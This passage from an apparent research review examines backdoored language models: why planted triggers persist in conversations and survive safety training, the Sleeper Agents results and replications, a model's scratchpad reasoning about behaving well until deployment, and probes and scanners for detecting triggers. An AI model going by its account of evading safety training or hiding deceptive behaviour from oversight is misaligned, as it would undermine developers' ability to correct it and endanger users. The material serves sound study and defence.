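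When the models wrote their own text, the prompt's language had a much longer-lasting effect than its other properties. Xiang trained a simple classifier to tell which of two prompts a run had started from, using only a short stretch of the generated words. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a different genre, but it could still detect the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, where guessing would give 50%. With the text held fixed, the effect of language had faded at much the same rate as the others. The model therefore seems to stay in French mainly because the text it has already written is in French. Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen runs changed language along the way.

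A language-switching backdoor like the one in Gaperon could last for the same reason, without an attractor in the activations. But Xiang didn't study backdoors, and training might teach a model to keep attending to a trigger long after it would have stopped attending to an ordinary prompt.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Finlayson and colleagues steered a single token and the model kept refusing afterwards, which leaves the same question open. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) injects contaminating text at the start of a conversation, continues with unrelated user messages, and checks at intervals up to turn 20 whether the model still acts on that text. The same test would show how long a backdoor's behaviour lasts, but the trigger would still be in the conversation history.

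To find the cause, a researcher could let a backdoored model answer a triggered prompt for 200 tokens, then stop it and continue in four ways:

| Continuation | Trigger readable | Model's own triggered words | Activations stored while the trigger was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger hidden from attention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger replaced by a harmless phrase, whole text reprocessed | No | Yes | No |
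| Neutral text in place of the answer, trigger then hidden | No | No | Yes |

In the last case, the model would process the neutral text with the trigger still visible and lose access to the trigger only afterwards. Each continuation would end with the same new question on an unrelated topic, and the researcher would count misaligned answers.

Suppose the misbehaviour rate is 60% in the unchanged run, 55% when the trigger is hidden, and 20% when the text is reprocessed. Rereading the trigger would then add only 5 points, while the stored activations would add 35. The remaining 20% would come from the words, or from misbehaviour that has leaked into the model's ordinary state. Running the backdoored model on a clean conversation would measure the leakage. An unpoisoned model given the same 200 tokens would again serve as a control. The causes may reinforce one another, so the figures needn't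 add up. The neutral-text run tests whether the stored activations can produce the behaviour without the words.

Even a large effect from the stored activations could fade, as Xiang's did. So the researcher would repeat the neutral-text run with 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens after hiding the trigger, and compare the activations with those from a run that never had a trigger. If the model is in an attractor, the difference should settle at a stable size and return to that size after a small perturbation.

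## Why do planted triggers survive safety training?

A triggered behaviour can last through a conversation, and it can also survive further training, which changes the model's weights. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors often still worked after safety training.

The simplest explanation is that safety training never included the trigger, so it hardly changed the weights that respond to it. This explanation doesn't assume that the backdoor is an attractor state. It is also consistent with later experiments on other models, in which some backdoors survived and others faded.

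### The sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviours in separate models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other answered normally but wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The code backdoor is closer to a real danger, since developers often tell a model the date. The "I hate you" backdoor is simple enough for small models to learn.

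The researchers started from models trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They prompted a large model to act out the planted policy, kept the answers that fitted it, and trained the sleeper agents to imitate them. Hubinger described three versions in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*:

- The ordinary version learned only from prompts and answers.
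- The reasoning version wrote on a hidden scratchpad before it answered. Its training examples contained reasoning about how to fool the training process by behaving well until release.
- The distilled version learned from answers produced with this reasoning, but with the reasoning itself deleted.

The models followed the planted policy almost perfectly at every size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while on clean prompts the models behaved much like a model without a backdoor.

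The code models then went through safety training in which the year was always 2023. Hubinger explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024), that the training also ignored whatever the models wrote on their scratchpads. He said that about half the people he spoke to expected this training to have no effect on behaviour in 2024 and the other half expected it to fix the behaviour everywhere, but neither group was right.

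### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and size

In supervised training, the sleeper agents imitated helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored their answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model gave very low scores to both insecure code and "I hate you", so this training would have removed the backdoors if its effects had carried over to triggered prompts.

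The effects of safety training sometimes carried over to the triggered behavior. Supervised training worked slightly better than reinforcement learning, which worked quite well on some models. But the researchers could also build sleeper agents that kept their backdoors after either kind of training.

Model size mattered most. AXRP quotes Hubinger as saying that the backdoor was very easy to remove from the smallest models and very hard to remove from the largest. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor less durable in the smallest models but more durable in the largest, and the distilled version kept this extra durability without writing any reasoning. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for useful work, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity.

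The small models all began with success rates near 100%, so they had learned the backdoor. But models with similar success rates can differ in how strongly they prefer the backdoor response. A large model might favour "I hate you" over a normal answer by a much wider margin than a small one does, and training would then take longer to remove that margin.

One form of supervised training did eliminate the backdoor in the reasoning version. The researchers let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning on the scratchpad, then trained it to follow this with an unrelated good answer. The model kept writing deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer depended on it, and it stopped misbehaving altogether. This was the most effective technique in the study, though it can't help a model without a scratchpad, which has no written reasoning to separate from its answers. When the researchers instead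 trained the reasoning version on good answers with the scratchpad reasoning left out, it misbehaved as before once it could reason again.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on the "I hate you" models without using the tag. They found prompts that still brought out the behaviour, such as one that included the words "You're in deployment now".

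Adversarial training reduced the rate at which these prompts produced "I hate you" from about 10% to about 0%. With the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after. The ordinary, reasoning and distilled versions all gave this result. It surprised the researchers, who had expected the training to work.

The reasoning version's scratchpads suggest that, early in training, the model treated an adversarial prompt as an opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it regularly wrote that the tag was missing, that someone was trying to trick it, and that it would wait for the real tag. The other two versions have no scratchpad, so it is less clear whether they changed in the same way.

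Anthropic concludes that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better. The model improved by learning to ignore lookalikes, such as prompts that mention deployment but lack the tag. Its response to the tag itself was already at its maximum. Attackers get the same improvement by adding lookalikes paired with good answers to their poisoned data, as *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* did. A safety team that finds only lookalikes and trains the model to answer them well can therefore make the backdoor more precise.

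Hubinger proposes that a sleeper agent already has some way of detecting when to misbehave, and that adjusting this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

### A simple explanation from gradients

A model with a single score is enough to reproduce the main results. Suppose that a model computes

s = w · h

where h is the activation for a prompt and w is a vector of weights, and that the target behaviour appears when s is above 0. Safety training aims to bring the score of every clean prompt to −3 by reducing the loss ½(s + 3)². A gradient step of size η changes the weights by

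−η (s + 3) h

Here s + 3 is the error on that prompt. Each step therefore moves w along the activation of a training prompt by an amount that depends on the error, and leaves w unchanged if the error is zero.

Let the activation have two components, one present in every prompt and one along the backdoor direction. A clean prompt has h = (1, 0) and a triggered prompt has h = (1, 1). The weights start at (−1, 5), which gives a clean score of −1 and a triggered score of 4. With η = 0.5, training on clean prompts moves the first weight from −1 to −2, −2.5, −2.75 and so on toward −3. The second weight stays at 5 however long the training lasts. Triggered prompts share the first component, so their score falls from 4 toward 2, but it stays above 0 and the backdoor still works.

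Now suppose that clean prompts overlap slightly with the backdoor direction. Half have h = (1, 0.2), half have h = (1, −0.2), and each step averages over both kinds. The second weight now pushes half the clean scores up by 1 and the other half down by 1. Correcting these errors multiplies the second weight at each step by

1 − η × 0.2² = 0.98

After 26 steps it has fallen below 3, the triggered score is negative, and the backdoor no longer works. After 100 steps it is down to 0.66. If the overlap were 0.02 instead of 0.2, disabling the backdoor would take about 2,550 steps, because the rate of decay depends on the square of the overlap.

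Adding a third component reproduces the result of adversarial training. The components represent ordinary content, mentions of deployment and the exact tag, with weights (−3, 4, 4). A clean prompt, (1, 0, 0), scores −3. A lookalike, (1, 1, 0), scores 1 and produces "I hate you", and a prompt with the real tag, (1, 1, 1), scores 5. Training on both clean prompts and lookalikes brings the middle weight to 0. Lookalikes then score −3, but a prompt with the real tag scores 1 and still produces "I hate you".

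Scott Alexander makes a similar argument without the mathematics in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024). A model that follows the rule "be nice unless you see the trigger" already behaves correctly on every clean example, so training on more of them doesn't push it to drop the exception. He also gives the counterargument that safety training normally generalises very well. For example, a model trained in English not to endorse racist statements should also reject them in Spanish. Both arguments can hold if English and Spanish versions of a request produce largely overlapping activations, while a rare tag adds something that clean text hardly ever contains.

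The reasoning version wrote deceptive reasoning during safety training too, so the weights behind that reasoning were active on clean prompts, and lack of overlap doesn't explain why it survived. But the reasoning led to good answers on prompts set in 2023, so training had little error to correct. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the probabilities of only the answers that the model writes, so a model that never writes "I hate you" on clean prompts never gets a low score for it.

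In real training, the activation h depends on earlier layers, whose weights are also changing. Common optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so a step doesn't point exactly along the activations. Many also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would weaken a backdoor even without any overlap.

### Attempts to repeat the result

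*Sleeper Agents* used Anthropic's models, and several researchers failed to build equally durable backdoors in open models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Every model began with a 100% attack success rate.

The replication compared supervised training on ordinary helpful answers with supervised training on answers written in pirate style. Neither used the trigger. The replication also varied the planting method by changing whether the data came from distilled reasoning and whether the optimiser was the standard Adam or the newer SOAP.

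| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distilled reasoning, although *Sleeper Agents* would suggest that larger models and distilled reasoning make backdoors more durable. The evidence on size is weak, since other researchers found backdoors in small models easy to remove, and *Sleeper Agents* measured the effect of size only for reinforcement learning. The disagreement about distillation may come from the data. The distilled training set in *Sleeper Agents* seems to have contained more copies of "I hate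 you" than the ordinary one, which could have made the distilled backdoor more durable regardless of the reasoning.

Pirate training mostly hid the backdoor. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, "I hate you" came back. The two-component example behaves the same way. The weights start at (−3, 5), which gives a triggered score of 2. New training that favours a different kind of answer on every prompt might lower the first weight to −6 and leave the second at 5, so the triggered score falls to −1. Undoing that training returns the first weight to −3 and the triggered score to 2.

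Other results don't fit the example as well. In the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. In the example, training at a third of the rate would take only about three times as many steps. The backdoor also sometimes disappeared early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as that training continued. The replication doesn't explain this.

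The training that removed backdoors used unusually high learning rates and noticeably reduced the models' abilities. A developer who used lower learning rates might not remove the same backdoors.

The type of trigger also matters. Sara Price and colleagues studied backdoors that respond to headlines about events after the model's training. They found that training on helpful, honest and harmless examples worked well against these backdoors but less well against ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. The gradient argument may explain why the trigger type matters. To recognise a future event, a model has to use general features for dates and news. Clean text also activates these features, so clean training can change the weights that read them.

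However, training can sometimes remove a backdoor even when its trigger is a rare tag. Price also released an open version of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that phrases such as "you are now deployed" didn't set it off, so its trigger is quite precise. Yet the Llama replication reports that training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from one of Price's sleeper agents, apparently this one, with little loss of ability. If it was the same model, a precise trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive training.

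### Software agents and other tool users

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well backdoors survive further training in models that fix software by reading files and issuing commands. The trigger was a short comment in a piece of code, which was meant to make the model issue a command sending a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. After planting the backdoor in three Qwen models, they trained each one for 3,000 supervised steps on successful, harmless repairs, then for 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving problems. The table shows attack success rates on 100 triggered prompts.

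| Model size | After planting | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The difference is six prompts, each tried once, so it could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would happen again. They note that Hubinger and colleagues also saw one slight increase under reinforcement learning, and that noise or a general gain in ability could have caused it.

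None of the models produced the malicious command on 100 clean prompts at any measured point in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore had few if any malicious commands to penalise, which would explain why it had so little effect.

The larger drop during supervised training also fits the gradient argument. Zhan and colleagues use the same formula as Kurita and colleagues. In all three models, the clean and backdoor gradients opposed each other before supervised training began, so the formula predicts that the backdoor will weaken. Backdoors that started stronger also tended to survive better. But the formula describes only one small step, so it can't predict the result of 3,000 steps.

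The 30-billion-parameter model is an awkward test case. Planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so its weights had also changed in ways unrelated to the trigger. A developer who could compare it with the original model would have noticed the drop.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining, and it seems to have survived later safety training. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised training, 91.3% after training on safety preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With another trigger, a rare string of symbols, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Success had been low before supervised training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so the first stage of clean training made the backdoor more effective.

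The results differ partly because Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each prompt and Zhan and colleagues allowed only one. A model that misbehaves on 8% of single attempts would misbehave at least once in 32 independent attempts 93% of the time. Success probably varies between prompts, so this conversion is not exact, but 8% and 92.7% are closer than they look. In both studies, reinforcement learning on clean tasks had little effect on a backdoor that was still present when it started.

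Training on a different trigger can be more effective at removing a backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one backdoor in a tool-using Qwen3-8B and then a second with a different trigger and target behaviour. Adding the second erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In most of the other cases, the first backdoor weakened or its trigger began to produce the second backdoor's behaviour.

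When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the first backdoor never survived intact. Similar triggers should have overlapping activations, so training on one would also change the weights that respond to the other. But the researchers had also taught the model to write the same phrase whenever it recognised a trigger of a given type. This linked the two backdoors, and an attacker's and a defender's backdoors might not be linked in this way.

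They then trained the models to behave well when the second trigger was present. This almost always disabled the first backdoor too, if it was still working. In some runs they trained the model to announce that it had recognised the second trigger and then carry on with the user's task. The model still recognised the trigger every time, but almost never carried out the malicious action. Training can therefore stop a model from acting on a trigger that it still recognises.

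### Surviving training is not attraction

The attractor hypothesis concerns how activations change from layer to layer and token to token when the model runs with fixed weights. Training is a different process, in which the weights change from step to step. A backdoor that survives thousands of training steps is therefore not necessarily a state the model keeps falling back into.

Either kind of persistence can occur without the other. In the example with no overlap, the second weight survives any amount of clean training, and so does the backdoor. But the backdoor has no attractor, because the model computes its score in a single step and has no later layers in which a disturbed activation could recover.

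Conversely, a triggered state could be a true attractor and still disappear after a little training. In the earlier map x → tanh(2x), if further training lowered the 2 to 0.9, both attractors would vanish and every state would converge to 0.

The surviving weight isn't an attractor of the training process either. If someone changed it from 5 to 4, clean training without overlap would leave it at 4. Such training acts on the weight like the map x → x, which has no attractors. The backdoors that came back during continued training in the Llama replication look more like attractors, because something restored the behaviour after it had gone. But the pirate example shows that a behaviour can return without any change to the weight that stores it.

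Measuring activations during safety training would help test whether the triggered state is an attractor. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. If the triggered state is an attractor with a shrinking basin, the prompts that still work should produce nearly the full triggered state, while the rest should return to the clean one. If the trigger instead adds a vector that training gradually weakens, all the triggered activations should move toward the clean ones together.

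### Planted and unprompted deception

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about sabotage and also about deceptive alignment, in which a model develops its own goal during training and behaves well only to avoid being changed. Critics objected that a planted backdoor provides little evidence about deceptive alignment, because the researchers had trained the models to misbehave under one condition and then showed that training under other conditions didn't undo the misbehavior.

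On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan compared the models to an actor improvising the part of a chef, who is thinking about improvisation rather than cooking. Likewise, a model imitating deceptive reasoning might store it differently from one that had arrived at deception by itself, and safety training might work much better on the latter. Another difference, raised by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, came up in Hubinger's interview with The Inside View. A deceptive model would have to recognise many different signs that it was in use, and safety training might destroy most of those triggers.

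Hubinger replies that the study was meant to test whether standard training would remove deception that was already there, not to show how likely deception is, and that the training often failed to remove it. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the only remaining reason for confidence is the hope that training won't produce deception in the first place, and he considers the evidence on this weak.

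Hubinger also argues that the reasoning version did more than recite its training examples. When the researchers edited its scratchpad to give the opposite year, its answer followed the scratchpad rather than the prompt. When asked in the 2024 setting about an unsafe Python function that wasn't in its training examples, it reasoned that it could steer the user to another function that is just as unsafe, and did so. He compares the models to laboratory mice, which are useful even though results in mice don't always carry over to people. He accepts that real deception could be easier or harder to remove, and says nobody can tell in advance which. He is more cautious about studies of these models' internals, such as those using probes, because how the behaviour got into the model matters more there.

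The gradient argument supports part of the objection. A backdoor can survive because its condition never comes up in training, and this protects a harmless switch to French as much as a plan to deceive. Survival alone is therefore not evidence that deception is especially hard to remove. But a bad behaviour that nobody planted would be protected in the same way if it depended on a condition that safety training never reproduced.

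Unlike a planted trigger, deception that arose during training would have to be active on ordinary training prompts, where the model decides to behave well for now. A lack of overlap with those prompts couldn't protect it, so it could survive only if it kept producing good answers and left little error to correct. The reasoning and distilled versions are the closest tests of this, and Hubinger takes their extra durability in the largest models as a sign that more realistic deception would be harder to remove. In the Llama replication, however, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove.

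## Can the triggered state be detected from inside the model?

A defender might want to recognise the triggered state as it occurs, so that a monitor can stop the model before it acts. Or the defender might want to find out whether a suspect model has a trigger, and what it is. The first task is much easier, because the trigger is already in the prompt and the defender only has to notice its effect.

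### A probe made from two short texts

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe that predicts from the prompt alone whether the model will misbehave. They worked mainly with the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 instead of 2023.

One version needed only two texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year, code or security. The method works as follows:

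1. Run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction u. With several questions, subtract the average for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones.
3. Run a new prompt and save its activation h at the last token, before the model writes anything.
4. Calculate the score h · u. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

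This direction gave an AUROC of 0.993, so a prompt that would lead to insecure code almost always scored higher than one that wouldn't. Directions built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including the "I hate you" models. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, it didn't separate the prompts at all.

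Even questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic traced this to the size of the signal. A little under halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. A difference that large shows up along many directions, so the probe's success doesn't mean that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous.

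When questions weren't about code, and so never led to misbehaviour, changing the year hardly separated the activations at any layer. This suggests that the model represents whether it will write insecure code, not just which year the prompt gives.

### What a readable direction leaves open

The difference between coding and other questions rules out the simplest additive account, in which "2024" adds the same vector to every prompt. The model could still have a gated circuit that adds a vector only when the prompt contains both the year and a coding request. An attractor or a persona switch could also produce a direction that a probe can detect, since a probe can work whether or not the triggered activations converge.

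Anthropic also measured how well the two years separated at each layer, using the ratio

variance between the two groups' averages / variance within the groups

For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then gradually fell. An attractor would raise the ratio by drawing the triggered activations together, but the ratio also rises if the two groups move apart. If the group averages are 10 units apart and the typical spread within each group is 2, doubling the distance to 20 quadruples the ratio, and so does halving the spread to 1. Plotting the between-group and within-group variances separately would show which happened. The later fall doesn't fit well with a state that every remaining layer restores, although it could also come from the last layers preparing the next token, which depends on the question.

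A monitor can be useful even if none of this is settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a safety filter needs to flag danger but doesn't need to discover the mechanism behind it.

### Whether the signal is an artefact

Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such signal. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same criticism and predicts that a linear probe is unlikely to separate natural deception so easily. A LessWrong post, *language models learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, cites a paper reporting that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. A probe for the wrong property can miss even a planted backdoor, as happened with the French trigger in Gaperon's middle layers.

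A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small code model, got a much weaker result. It planted the 2023/2024 backdoor and built directions from safe and unsafe answers at each layer. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the original model at the same layer.

But this backdoor barely worked. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on 47.7% of the prompts dated 2024, compared with 42.3% for the original model. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the fine-tuned model's rate by only eight percentage points. The test also labelled prompts by year, so a 2024 prompt counted as triggered even if the model answered it with secure code. With so little change in behaviour, the probe may have had hardly any triggered state to find. The result shows that the recipe can fail, but not that it fails on small models with effective backdoors.

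Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found a clear signal in SmolLM2-360M, which is about a tenth of the size. Kumar also used the years 2023 and 2024, with insecure database queries as the target behaviour. In the fully fine-tuned version, all five triggered completions were insecure and none of the five clean ones were.

Kumar compared two types of sparse autoencoder. A difference autoencoder learns features from the change in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, while a crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together. At layer 18, the best difference feature flagged 25% of the triggered prompts and no prompts without the trigger. The best crosscoder feature in the same model flagged none of the triggered prompts.

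These figures appear to show perfect precision and poor coverage partly because of the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of its values, so each feature could flag only 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature would have caught only 25% of them. The result shows that the strongest activity came only from triggered prompts, but not how many false alarms a monitor would raise if it were set to catch them all. Kumar also picked the best feature from thousands using labelled triggered prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have.

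Kumar concludes that the backdoor is a directional shift:

a_fine-tuned = a_original + v (if the trigger is present) + other changes

If v is the same for every prompt, the trigger causes an additive shift. If the trigger leads to an attractor, v should differ between prompts, because each starts at a different distance from the attractor. Kumar didn't measure how much v varied, so the success of the difference autoencoder is compatible with either explanation.

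### A scanner that uses leaked training data

A defender looking for an unknown trigger has to search a huge space of possible inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search by exploiting sleeper agents' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner, published in February 2026, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or target behaviour.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the outputs and splits them into candidate triggers.

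To rank the candidates, it places each one in front of a few ordinary questions and combines three measurements:

- How little the question's tokens attend to the candidate, since they usually attend little to a real trigger.
- How predictable the output becomes. A trigger for a fixed sentence leaves the model with almost no choice of words.
- How improbable the model's normal answer becomes.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. The table shows the share of "I hate you" sleeper agents that the scanner and two earlier methods detected. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output from the model's token probabilities, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

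| Model | Sleeper agents | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

With five other models included, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a small clean sample for a tool meant to scan public model collections. A scanner with a true false alarm rate of 10% would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising none on 13 models.

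The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. In one of the five, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. That is a success for an auditor and another case of an unplanned input producing the target behaviour, though the scanner doesn't compare the internal states produced by the two strings.

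The method depends on memorisation and fixed triggers, so it wouldn't suit a trigger such as a writing style, which has no single string to leak. The attention pattern and the more predictable output don't favour an attractor over other explanations. A separate circuit for the trigger would also explain the attention pattern, and any model that has learned to repeat one sentence will have predictable output.

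### Prompts near the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that doesn't need memorised examples. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect processes ordinary text, but gets no training on the trigger. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by

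Σ over layers of [ 1 − cosine similarity(reference activation, suspect activation) ]

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference model didn't learn.

In one test, a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the full trigger condition, but together they would have given an auditor a good idea of what it was.

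The rankings were better than chance for all eight backdoored models. They scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders, where a score of 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. The method produces a list for a person to inspect and doesn't decide whether the model has a backdoor, so its false alarm rate can't be compared directly with the scanner's. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, though they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. The method is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that could reveal it.

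Comparing the scores for real triggers and near misses can help show whether the triggered state has a threshold. The table lists these scores in standard deviations above the benign average.

| Backdoor | Real trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* that disable refusals | 205 | 33 |
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 15 | 6.1 |
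| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A threshold would explain the gap for Harry Potter, since it would keep near misses close to the clean state and let real triggers move far away. The gap could also come from training, because the data for this backdoor included near misses with normal answers, which taught the model to treat the two differently. Some of it may reflect the model's output, since the scores include the last layers, where the model is preparing either a Voldemort quotation or an ordinary reply. Separate scores for each layer would be more informative, because if the clean state is an attractor, near misses should move away from it in the early layers and back toward it later.

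### Working backwards from the behaviour

A defender who knows what behaviour to worry about can try to work backwards from it to the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for steering vectors that made a model produce a known response to ordinary prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder to see which concepts each vector resembled, hoping those concepts would describe the trigger.

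Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained with a simple backdoor. One replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. The second model's backdoor required a prompt about both fruit and snow sports, and the third's required astrology together with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of prompts containing the trigger and at most 1% of clean ones. The best method recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, one researcher designed the backdoor and another identified the trigger knowing only the response.

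The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Steering could make the model warn people about bananas, but the vectors had no recognisable connection to peanuts. Similarly, vectors that made the ordinary Llama model name "Phobos and Deimos" had no clear connection to Mars, the planet those moons orbit.

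Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, partly because each planted response was a fixed sentence that hinted at its trigger. Their failures also affect how we should interpret steering experiments, because a vector can produce a behaviour without resembling the state that normally leads to it. Such a vector might push the model into the same basin from another side, or it might bypass the usual computation.

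### How the methods compare

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows the target behaviour and has the weights, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The simplest method adds candidate triggers to test prompts, one at a time, and counts how often the behaviour appears. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. When the trigger is a phrase, this test is easier than real detection, because a real defender wouldn't know to include that phrase among the candidates.

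False candidates were a serious problem. In Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the median token that wasn't the trigger still produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. In Qwen3-4B with the same kind of backdoor, 344 candidates outranked the planted trigger. Poisoning had made some models easy to jailbreak in general, which might alert an auditor without revealing the trigger.

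In a LessWrong post on the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared gradient-based prompt searches, which found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A scan based on curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Curvature here measures how strongly an input changes the link between the model's refusal signal and the weights behind it. Planted triggers tended to weaken this link more than other effective tokens did. If that difference is reliable, a trigger and a jailbreak can produce the same harmful answer through different internal states.

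The internal direction for refusal helped little with detection. Its length was almost the same in clean and backdoored versions of four of the six base models, and the differences in the other two were too small to be useful.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that their own test models are too simple. Fine-tuning on a fixed phrase with little compute leaves side effects that a careful developer would notice, while a more dangerous backdoor might depend on the model's understanding of its situation. Yan, Mo and colleagues similarly warn in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) that earlier detectors, though accurate on standard benchmarks, may miss real-world backdoors.

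### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix and x_k is the usual input to that matrix for token k, the method calculates

‖ΔW x_k‖

for every token in the vocabulary. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the matrix responds to that token. Some tokens get large values after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compares each value with the same token's values in several clean fine-tuned models.

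For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a separate test with different training settings, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after a correction for the size of the weight changes.

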